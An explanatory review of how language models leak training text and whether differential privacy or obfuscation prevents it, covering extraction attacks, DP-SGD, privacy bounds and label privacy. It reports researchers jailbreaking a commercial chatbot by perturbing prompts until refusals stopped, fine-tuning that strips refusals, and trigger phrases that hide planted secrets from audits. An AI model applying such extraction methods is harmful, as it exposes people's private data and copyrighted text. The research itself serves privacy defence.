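# Can text obfuscation replace differential privacy against training-data extraction from language models?

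## How language models leak their training text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by picking likely continuations. Developers train one by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights on a large body of text, such as web pages, books, source code and, in some products, private email. The weights mostly retain general information, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but they also retain some content from particular documents. Under the right prompt, a model can output passages from those documents word for word, including names and telephone numbers. Researchers have proposed two remedies. Developers can train with differential privacy, which provably limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, or they can obfuscate the text before training, for instance by paraphrasing it or removing names, which provides no provable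 limit.

Writers often use "memorisation" and "extraction" interchangeably, but they mean different things. A model has memorised a training example if its weights hold information specific to that example. Extraction happens when someone queries the model and gets back training content they did not already have. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model must have memorised a passage before anyone can extract it. A passage that has been memorised will not necessarily be extracted.

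### Why training rewards memorising rare strings

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the most common design the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole passage is a product:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, the negative logarithm of that product, over the whole training set. The loss would be lowest if the model gave probability 1 to the actual next token after every prefix in the data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that memorising is, in that sense, the optimal solution to the task.

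A language model can predict much of ordinary prose from its regularities, without storing any one document. Because a random string has no regularities, any model that has learned only general patterns will have a loss of about 30 bits on nine random digits (the base-2 logarithm of a billion), and it can reduce that loss only by storing the digits. Rare strings of this kind are often sensitive, such as account numbers, passwords and telephone numbers.

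An early experiment in *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) suggests that models can leak training text without being badly over-trained. The researchers added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. The network had too little capacity to memorize the whole dataset, and they stopped training when it predicted unseen text best. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, the network supplied the remaining digits.

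### Three attacks and what each one needs

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Suppose someone has a patient's discharge letter and suspects that a particular clinic trained a model on its files. Confirming that the letter was in the training data would reveal that the patient was treated there. The attacker needs the letter and a score from the model, usually its loss on that letter. Strong versions of the attack also require knowledge of the model's architecture and training set-up, similar data, and the money to train many reference models for comparison.

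Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They scored the membership inference attack by AUC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one pass over a typical amount of data, AUC stayed under 0.7. It rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model made two passes over half the data. They also found no correlation between success at membership inference and at extraction, so a good result on one is poor evidence about the other.

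Prefix extraction recovers the training text itself, not just whether a given text was in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee et al., 2022) gives an example in which the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the attacker types "My phone number is", and the model's most likely continuation is the number. The attacker must know or guess the words that preceded the secret, but needs only the model's text output. Researchers usually supply 50 tokens of a known training document and check whether the model reproduces the next 50. This is a sensible audit of the weights, but it assumes a strong attacker, since an outsider seldom knows the exact words that precede a stranger's record.

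The simplest attack is to ask a chat model about a named person, for example "What is Jane Doe's email address?" The attacker needs only a name and perhaps an employer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) put such questions to multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* The largest model returned the right email address for about 0.06% of prompts and the right phone number for fewer than 0.01%. Even a correct email address may not show memorization, because anyone can guess jane.doe@company.com from the name. When the team instead supplied the text preceding the personal information, most of the correct completions came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number.

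*Hubble* (2025), a suite of models with biographies inserted into the training data, also shows that extraction depends on what the attacker already knows. Attacks succeeded less often when the prompt contained less of the biography. A model could be made to produce a long random identifier when given all the text that preceded it, but not when given only the person's name. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may also invent details about little-known people, so an attacker can't be sure which answers are true.

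An attacker's access to the model is independent of what they know about the training data. The survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the weights, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and get back full probabilities, a few top candidates or plain text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, so refusal policies and output filters on a company's server don't restrict them.

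### The early measurements

*The Secret Sharer* also introduced the canary, an invented secret that a developer plants in the training data to measure leakage. The developer picks a sentence with a blank, fills the blank at random, inserts the sentence a chosen number of times and trains as usual. Afterwards the model scores the planted sentence and every other way of filling the blank. The planted one's position in that list, counted from the most likely, is its rank, and

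exposure = log₂(number of possible fillings) − log₂(rank)

In one test the canary was "The random number is 281265017", one of a billion possibilities. It ranked first, well ahead of a runner-up that differed by one digit, so its exposure was the maximum, about 30. A sentence that nobody had planted would typically score about 1. An attacker who searches systematically can find a secret with high exposure, but the model won't necessarily produce it by accident. In this test the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, not 2.

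Canaries only work if someone plants them before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this requirement by using identifiers that already occur in web text, so an auditor can test a finished model without retraining it.

Research moved from planted secrets to real ones when Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a model OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated large amounts of text without a particular target and ranked the results by how much more likely they were under GPT-2 than a comparison measure would suggest. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, more than 600 were verbatim training text. One gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The attack used the model's probabilities but not its weights.

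Some of these strings appeared in only one document, though a string can recur many times within a document. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence present ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one present once. Models very rarely generated sequences that had no duplicates, and the membership tests then in use did little better than chance on them. Of two models of the same size, the one trained on deduplicated text emitted about a twentieth as much training data as the other. The deduplication removed exact copies, so reworded copies would have remained.

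Larger models also leak more of their training text. Within the GPT-Neo family, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the extractable share of their test sequences by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts had a similar effect, with the largest of those models completing 33% of the sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. These results come from a sample deliberately weighted towards repeated text, so they are weak evidence of how much of an ordinary dataset is extractable. The same study found some memorisation even of text repeated only a few times, so deduplication reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

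### Verbatim, near-verbatim and probabilistic extraction

Those early tests mostly checked whether the model's output exactly matched the training text under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This standard, called verbatim extraction, misses many outputs that still reveal the training text, such as a telephone number with a changed space. Near-verbatim extraction therefore also accepts outputs within a few token edits of the original.

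Real products also sample from likely tokens, so the same prompt can give different answers. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how often the training text appears. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) calls a passage extractable at (n, p) if n queries produce it at least once with probability p or more. If a single query succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n queries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

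Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, illustrate this with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 1 13B. The greedy output is slightly wrong, so a test that requires it to match exactly records no extraction. But the model has a 0.1431 probability of producing the exact text on each try, or about one in seven, and a roughly 95% chance of producing it at least once in twenty tries. The probability per try rises to at least 0.716 if versions within five token edits also count.

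The choice of definition changes the headline rate by a factor of four. For 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the same team reports:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training cutoff, which is good evidence that the method detects memorisation rather than lucky guesses.

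### Where extraction stands in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how much training text models memorise vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as proof. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier figures of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences and stresses that memorisation is uneven across the data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a match cannot be interpreted without knowing how often the model produces comparable text that was not in its training data. With ten-token continuations, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% measured on passages from after the training cutoff. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore due to the text being predictable rather than memorised. With 50-token continuations,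 the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

The same comparison shows that models memorise much more text than anyone could feasibly extract. Llama 3.1 70B met the threshold for memorisation on 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim within 100,000 queries per passage, or 18.7% if small edits count. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take almost seven times the age of the universe to produce at a thousand queries a second. Much memorised text is therefore impractical to extract today, but it is still in the weights, and a better attack might recover it.

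Refusals and filters in commercial chat systems only partly prevent extraction. Between August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems with text access alone. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the team jailbroke it by randomly altering the prompt until it stopped refusing. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%. Most of the team's experiments on other books yielded 10% or less.

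Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, can undo the refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries into prose, and then obtained verbatim runs of more than 460 words from books outside the fine-tuning set. These long runs are real extraction, but the paper's better-known claim, recovery of up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker because it counts matches as short as five words. Cooper objects that such matches can be coincidence or can come from the summary; the usual minimum is 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports him. When they tested models on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words.

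Famous novels are easier to extract because the web holds many copies of them. A private letter may exist only once, which is consistent with the very low hit rates that Luo and colleagues report for contact details. The risk rises when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own small collection of text for several passes. Wang and Asokan (2026) did this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, using 10,000 Enron emails and five passes. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. An attacker with a redacted copy of the emails could have one such model, LLaDA-8B, fill in the missing personal details, and it restored 40.5% of the email addresses exactly. Redacting the copy that outsiders receive did not prevent this, because the model had trained on the originals.

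A developer can protect sensitive records with differential privacy, which leaves each record unchanged but limits what the model can learn from it, or with obfuscation, which changes the record before ordinary training. Can obfuscation replace differential privacy?

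## The case for a formal guarantee through private training

Supporters of differential privacy (DP) want a guarantee that holds for every record in the training data and against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. Testing a finished model can't provide this, because a test covers only the attacks the testers thought to run. DP instead constrains the training procedure so that removing any one record would barely change the probability of producing any particular model.

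Dwork and Roth (2014) motivate the demand for a formal guarantee with the failures of anonymisation in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records with the names removed by matching them to the voter roll. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified Netflix subscribers by matching their anonymised viewing histories to the Internet Movie Database. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a hospital reveals how many of its patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X carry it, anyone can subtract to learn whether Mr X carries it.

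Defenders of weaker methods sometimes argue that these methods protect most people and expose just a few. Dwork and Roth accept that weighing costs against benefits in this way can be a legitimate social judgement, but they point out that the people with unusual records may be the ones who need privacy most. This objection is stronger for language models, because rare strings are the ones they have to memorise.

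### Neighbouring datasets and the definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record. Some researchers define that difference as one extra record, and others as one record replaced with another. The developer has to choose what counts as a record, such as a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote.

Training is random, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models, each with some probability. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

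Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D contains an email with Jane Doe's account number and D′ is the same dataset without that email. Let S be the set of models that reveal the number in response to a certain prompt. If training on D′ produces a model in S with probability p, then training on D does so with probability at most e^ε × p + δ. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped.

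A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is 2,981. With δ = 0 the guarantee is "pure" DP. A positive δ allows a small probability that the pure guarantee fails, and δ must be very small. A procedure that picked one of N records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it always exposes someone. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore prefer a δ below 1/N.

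DP does not hide what a dataset shows about people in general. In Dwork and Roth's example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker is worse off, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so this is not a breach of his privacy under DP.

Quite different procedures can satisfy the definition of DP. One is randomised response, which reports a person's true answer only with a set probability. Training a neural network privately is more complicated, but two general properties of DP make it possible.

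### Post-processing and composition

Post-processing means computing something from the output of a DP procedure without going back to the data, and the result has the same guarantee as the output. This is because the models on which any given attack succeeds form a set S, and the definition of DP covers every S. The guarantee still holds if an attacker jailbreaks the model, queries it 100,000 times, downloads the weights, or fine-tunes it on unrelated books to remove its refusals.

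The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, because the definition of differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ in only one record. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how the developer trained it and may control every training record except the one under attack. An attacker can gain such control when the data is crowdsourced and anyone may contribute.

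Composition bounds the total privacy loss when the same data is used repeatedly. If a company trains two models on the same emails, each with ε = 1, the combined guarantee against an attacker who compares them is ε = 2 at worst, and the δs also add up. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* calls this the crucial property behind DP's success, because the greatest threat to privacy comes from combining pieces of information. Anonymisation has no equivalent rule, so Netflix could not calculate what its data would reveal when combined with someone else's film database.

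Composition also means that privacy losses add up. Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy under any method, including DP. The advantage of DP is that the data holder can keep a running total of the loss.

### Training with DP-SGD

Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. They take a small batch of examples and compute the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. They then adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeat the process thousands of times.

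A developer could train normally and add noise to the finished weights. But nobody has a tight estimate of how far one record can shift the final weights of a large network. As Abadi and colleagues explain, the noise would have to cover the worst case, and it would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, limits and blurs each record's influence at every step instead:

1. Sample a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability q.
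2. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Short gradients stay as they are, and long ones shrink to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Move the weights a small step against the result.
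6. After the last step, calculate the total ε and δ.

A toy model with two weights is trained on a batch of four emails, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Three ordinary emails have the gradients (0.3, −0.4), (−0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1), all shorter than C, so clipping does not change them. The fourth contains an account number that the model predicts badly, and its gradient is (6, 8), with length 10. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The four gradients then sum to (0.8, 0.7). Without clipping, the sum would be (6.2, 7.9), almost all of it from the fourth email.

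Suppose the random noise is (−1.1, 0.4). The noisy sum is then (−0.3, 1.1), and dividing by four gives (−0.075, 0.275). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights change by 0.0075 and −0.0275.

Without the fourth email, the clipped sum would have been (0.2, −0.1), and noise of (−0.5, 1.2) would have produced the same update. Both noise draws are ordinary. By the Gaussian formula, this update is about 1.17 times as likely with the email as without it, so someone who saw the update would learn very little about whether the email was there. Rarer draws give larger ratios with no upper limit, so DP-SGD needs a δ above zero.

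The same argument applies to real models, which have millions or billions of weights. Along the direction of any one example's gradient, the noise has standard deviation σC, and the example contributes at most C. The model still learns general patterns because thousands of examples have gradients in similar directions, which add up, while the noise does not grow with the batch, so private training benefits from very large batches.

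Random sampling strengthens the guarantee further because each record is absent from most steps, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. If each record is sampled with probability q and ε is at most 1, a step that is (ε, δ)-DP for the records in the batch is roughly (qε, qδ)-DP for the whole dataset.

The total depends heavily on the accounting method. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 with the best composition theorem available at the time, and ε ≈ 1.26 with their own "moments accountant", which tracks the noise distribution in more detail. Both figures describe the same algorithm with the same noise. Further improvements in accounting would probably reduce ε only slightly. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, note that current accountants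 nearly match what auditors achieve when they may choose the entire training set, however artificial.

The privacy proof covers the DP-SGD algorithm but not the code that implements it. Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, describe DP-SGD as difficult to implement correctly and efficiently at the scale of modern models. Their software library for Google therefore includes tools for auditing with canaries as well as for calculating ε. An audit can expose a bug in the code, but passing one doesn't replace the proof.

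Google has used the method to train a billion-parameter language model from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports training it for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Earlier Gemma models, trained without DP, all showed some. Using DP only for fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, which the model may already have memorised.

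### From the guarantee to a limit on extraction

The definition compares two probabilities, but a person whose account number is in the training data wants to know how likely an attacker is to get it. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives a limit on that probability from a DP guarantee.

They consider a training document made up of a prefix, which the attacker knows, and a secret, which the attacker wants. The attacker also knows how likely each possible value of the secret is, given the rest of the training data and any other information. They can send as many prompts as they like, choose each one in light of earlier answers and decode the output in any way. At the end they submit a list of at most m guesses and win if the secret is on it. Let κ (kappa) be the chance of winning with the best possible list and no access to the model. Then

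probability of extraction ≤ 1 − f(κ)

The function f describes how well the training procedure resists membership inference. Any membership test that wrongly flags a share α of the texts outside the training data must miss at least a share f(α) of the texts in it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced this way of stating DP guarantees.

The proof turns the extraction attack into a membership test. A tester runs the attack and concludes that the document was in the training data if its secret appears on the list. If the developer trained without the document, the model adds nothing to what the attacker already knew about the secret, so the test's false-positive rate, the probability that the secret still appears, is at most κ on average. If the developer trained with the document, the secret appears exactly when the extraction succeeds. The extraction success rate is therefore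 the test's true-positive rate, which DP caps at 1 − f(κ) for any test with a false-positive rate of at most κ.

For pure ε-DP the limit is the smaller of two quantities:

e^ε × κ  and  1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ)

The first bound applies the definition to the attack's success, which training on the document can make at most e^ε times as likely. The second applies it to the attack's failure. Without the document, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − κ, and training on the document can reduce that probability by at most a factor of e^ε.

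At ε = 8, with one guess allowed, the result varies enormously with the secret:

- For a random nine-digit number, κ is one in a billion. Multiplying by 2,981 gives about 3 in a million, so the number is safe for practical purposes.
- For a random four-digit PIN, κ is 1 in 10,000, and the limit is about 0.30. Three guesses, as a cash machine might allow, raise it to 0.89.
- For a diagnosis that is one of ten equally likely ones, κ is 0.1. The first quantity is 298, which is no limit on a probability, and the second is 0.9997. The guarantee would allow near-certain extraction.

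No proof that uses ε alone could lower these numbers, because Che and colleagues constructed an artificial procedure that satisfies the guarantee and leaks exactly as much as the formula allows. With ε = 8, such a procedure would reveal a random PIN about three times in ten. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) had already established the same inequality for an attacker with a single guess, and Che and colleagues extended it to repeated prompting and lists of guesses. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) derives equivalent limits by a different method.

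The limit holds on average over the possible values of the secret, not for each value separately. Also, κ accounts for whatever the attacker can learn from the rest of the training data. If a second email repeats the PIN, an attacker who knows that email can guess the PIN without the model, so κ is close to 1 and the formula offers no protection.

### How unpredictable a secret has to be

Che and colleagues restate the limit as a rule about min-entropy, a measure of how hard a secret is to guess. Min-entropy is −log₂ of the probability of the secret's likeliest value. If every value is equally likely, it is just log₂ of the number of values. Under pure ε-DP, an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most τ whenever the min-entropy is at least

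H* = ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

Each extra unit of ε therefore requires about 1.44 more bits of unpredictability. With ε = 8, one guess and an acceptable risk of τ = 10%, the threshold is 11.5 + 3.3, or about 14.9 bits. The nine-digit number has 29.9 bits and passes easily. The PIN has 13.3 bits and narrowly fails, though a random five-digit code, with 16.6 bits, would pass. The diagnosis has 3.3 bits and is far below the threshold.

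The developer could also lower ε, and the PIN would pass at any value up to about 6.9. No positive ε is low enough for the diagnosis, because a blind guess already succeeds 10% of the time. Even if the developer accepted a 20% risk, ε would have to be below 0.7.

Min-entropy depends on how likely the most common value is, not on how many values are possible, so it can be much lower than a secret's format suggests. If one customer in ten picked 1234, a PIN would have the same min-entropy as the diagnosis. For uneven distributions, a secret that meets the threshold is safe, but some secrets below it are also safe.

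### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

The worked examples use pure DP, which DP-SGD does not provide. But they also use a single ε, which leaves out most of the available information about DP-SGD. One run satisfies a series of (ε, δ) guarantees, with larger values of ε for smaller values of δ, and combining them gives a much better f.

Gomez and colleagues recommend summarising the combined guarantee with one number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with standard deviation 1. The guarantee means that deciding whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as deciding which curve a single random draw came from. The limit on extraction is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

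One of their examples is a published image-classification run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its μ is 1.57. The calculation needs only the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps, so a language model trained with the same three settings would have the same guarantee. Applied to the three secrets, with one guess each, it gives:

| Secret | Blind guess | Limit from pure ε = 8 | Limit from ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Limit from μ = 1.57 |
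|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a million | 13 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 30% | 30% | 1.6% |
| One of ten diagnoses | 10% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 61% |

The PIN benefits most and is reasonably safe in this run, although the headline ε suggests otherwise. The limit for the diagnosis is now meaningful, but an attacker's chance of guessing it could still rise from 10% to 61%, which would reveal a great deal. Stronger settings lower both limits. At μ = 0.5 (about ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵), the limit is 22% for the diagnosis and 0.06% for the PIN. For the nine-digit number, all three figures are tiny, and the pure guarantee gives the lowest because it has no δ.

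Comparing models by ε alone can therefore mislead. Gomez and colleagues show that a procedure with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ can be less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Kulynych and colleagues found a similar problem in the state-level data of the 2020 US census, which has a nominal ε of 10.6. Under a standard analysis, an attacker could improve on blind guessing by more than 99 percentage points, while the analysis by Kulynych and colleagues put the maximum at 52 for the same release.

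### Measured leakage under private training

Measured leakage is usually far below even the tighter limits. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, with a variant of DP-SGD at values of ε from 0.05 to 16. They planted canaries between one and eight times and extracted none of them. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much training on a canary improved the model's score on it. The improvement never exceeded 0.006 with DP, while without DP it was 0.007 for canaries planted once and 0.552 for those planted eight times.

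The canaries planted once are uninformative because the model barely memorised them even without DP. DP had a large effect on the repeated canaries. But at ε above 4 the theory permits a score above 0.96, so the good results at ε = 8 or 16 do not follow from the guarantee. A developer who defends a large ε by pointing to failed attacks is relying on experiments, as a developer who obfuscates text must.

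An auditor who plants predictable canaries may mistake good guesses for leakage. In another test, with ε = 4, Che and colleagues sorted canaries by whether their min-entropy exceeded the threshold H*, here 9.09 bits. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it.

An audit can also miss a leak. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, without DP, on documents that paired a secret with an unrelated trigger phrase. Prompting with the secret's own prefix, the standard test for extraction, essentially never recovered the secret, but prompting with the trigger recovered it at least 98% of the time. Ordinary models are unlikely to contain such a trigger because someone has to plant it, but an auditor who did not know the phrase would have passed both models. The limit of 1 − f(κ) applies to every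 possible prompt, including triggers, as long as the whole process satisfies DP, from the selection of documents to the release of the model.

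## Randomised response on labels and on characters

Randomised response adds noise to the data before training, whereas DP-SGD adds it during training, so randomised response is the form of differential privacy closest to obfuscation. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects such as income. Each respondent gives the true answer with a set probability and otherwise gives a different answer chosen at random, so no one can be certain of a respondent's true answer from their reply.

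For a question with K possible answers, the probabilities are

Pr(report the true value) = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

Pr(report any one particular other value) = 1 / (e^ε + K − 1)

The first probability is e^ε times the second, so any output is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. This guarantee is pure ε-DP for the answer.

Suppose a clinic's patients each have one of ten equally likely diagnoses, and ε = 2. Since e² is about 7.39, a patient reports the true diagnosis with probability 7.39/16.39, or about 0.45, and each of the nine others with probability 0.061. Someone who believes the report will be right 45% of the time, compared with 10% for someone guessing without it. *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that no method of guessing can do better than 45%, though the proof requires the values to be equally likely beforehand. An attacker who knows that 90% of the patients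 have diabetes can be right 90% of the time by guessing diabetes every time, without reading any reports.

The clinic can still learn about its patients as a group. If 30% of them have asthma, about 17.8% of the reports will list asthma (0.061 + 0.39 × 0.30), and the clinic can solve that equation to estimate the true share. Individual reports quickly become less accurate as the number of possible values grows. At ε = 2, a yes-or-no answer is reported unchanged 88% of the time, but one of a hundred values is reported unchanged only 7% of the time.

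### Protecting only the labels

A classifier learns to predict a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from a medical image. Label differential privacy uses the ordinary DP inequality but counts two datasets as neighbours only if they differ in the label of a single example. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, give the example of online advertising, where the company already knows which adverts a person saw and the sensitive fact is whether the person then bought something. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, add that models are especially prone to memorise labels, which influence the loss most directly. A developer can drop a sensitive input from the data but can't train a classifier without labels.

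Plain randomised response would satisfy label DP, but it wastes probability on implausible answers. The RRWithPrior algorithm of Ghazi and colleagues avoids this by using a prior, meaning an estimate of how likely each label is before anyone looks at the true one:

1. Rank the K labels by their prior probability.
2. For each k from 1 to K, add up the prior probabilities of the top k labels and multiply the total by e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). The result is the chance of reporting the true label if only those k labels are allowed.
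3. Choose the k that gives the highest chance.
4. If the true label is among the top k, apply ordinary randomised response to those k labels. If it isn't, report one of them uniformly at random.

Suppose a photograph has a prior of 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 1.25% for each of eight other classes, with ε = 2. If the algorithm can report only "cat", it has a 60% chance of giving the right label. If it can report cat or dog, the chance is 0.88 × 0.90, or 79%, and if it can report any of the ten classes, the chance is 45%. The algorithm therefore reports either cat or dog, even if the photograph shows a deer. The guarantee is still ε = 2, because the choice of allowed labels depends only on the prior and not on the true label.

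Ghazi and colleagues prove that, if the prior is accurate, an ε-DP algorithm reports the true label most often by keeping the k most likely labels equally often and never reporting the rest, for the best choice of k. An algorithm that reports label A with probability q when A is true must also report A with probability at least e^(−ε) × q when another label is true. Each label that the algorithm sometimes keeps therefore leaves less probability for reporting the others correctly, so it is best to keep only the most likely ones.

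Where no prior is available, the algorithm builds one in stages. It splits the data, randomises the labels of the first part with ordinary randomised response, and trains a model on them. That model's predictions serve as the priors for randomising the labels of the second part, and the final model is trained on both parts. Because the algorithm reads each true label only once, the total privacy loss stays at ε however many passes the training makes over the randomised labels.

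On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two-stage training reached 86.1% accuracy at ε = 2 and 92.2% at ε = 3, against 95.0% without privacy. The best DP-SGD result cited at ε = 3 was 69.3%, but the comparison is biased towards label DP because the DP-SGD studies used smaller networks and a different definition of neighbouring datasets. It is fairer to compare how much accuracy each method lost when privacy was added. At ε = 8, one DP-SGD model fell from 80% to 73%, while one-stage label DP lost less than half a percentage point. With a hundred classes, two-stage training did poorly at low ε, reaching 28.7% at ε = 3, against 76.4% without privacy. Plain randomised response leaves only 17% of the labels unchanged at that setting.

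Liu and Ding (2026) point out in *BlockRR* that RRWithPrior can erase rare classes, since it never reports a label outside the top k. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, its accuracy averaged over classes was 50.1%, against 76.0% for plain randomised response. Their method, which gives rare labels some chance of surviving, recovered most of the lost accuracy but, at 74.0%, did not beat the plain version. They used one prior for the whole dataset, and the problem may be milder with a separate prior for each image. Liu and Huang (2026), in *RPWithPrior*, extend label DP to continuous labels, such as the value of a sale.

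Researchers have also applied label DP to the human preferences that developers use to tune language models. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the choice may reveal a political or moral view. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies randomised response with K = 2 to these choices, which leaves 73% of them unchanged at ε = 1. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, object that flipping choices at random biases the training. They instead rescale each example's training objective by a random factor that leaves the average update correct, and report good results on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their guarantee covers only the choice, and they assume that the attacker already knows the prompt and both responses.

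### Why label privacy leaves the text exposed

A developer who wants to prevent extraction can't make that assumption, because the text is what the attacker is after. If a company trains a classifier to sort emails into "complaint" and "other", label DP limits what the model reveals about how the company sorted Jane Doe's email. The email itself, including the account number, enters training unaltered. Datasets that differ only in the account number are not neighbours under label DP, so the guarantee does not limit how much the model reveals about the number. Ghazi and colleagues stress that their algorithms do not protect the inputs.

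Classifiers can leak the input text they were trained on, though not easily. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, trained a model to assign Reddit posts to one of 100 forums. They planted a canary of ten random words 100 times in the rarest forum, and near-copies with different endings in the other forums. Their attack takes the first nine words, tries every word in the vocabulary as the tenth, and ranks the candidates by the probability the model then gives to the canary's forum. The right word was among the top 100 candidates in nine runs out of ten, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The attack recovered the last two words in at most three runs out of ten and never recovered the last three. With ten copies of the canary instead of 100, it found the last word in one run out of ten. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023) made the search more efficient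 by using a second model to propose candidate words.

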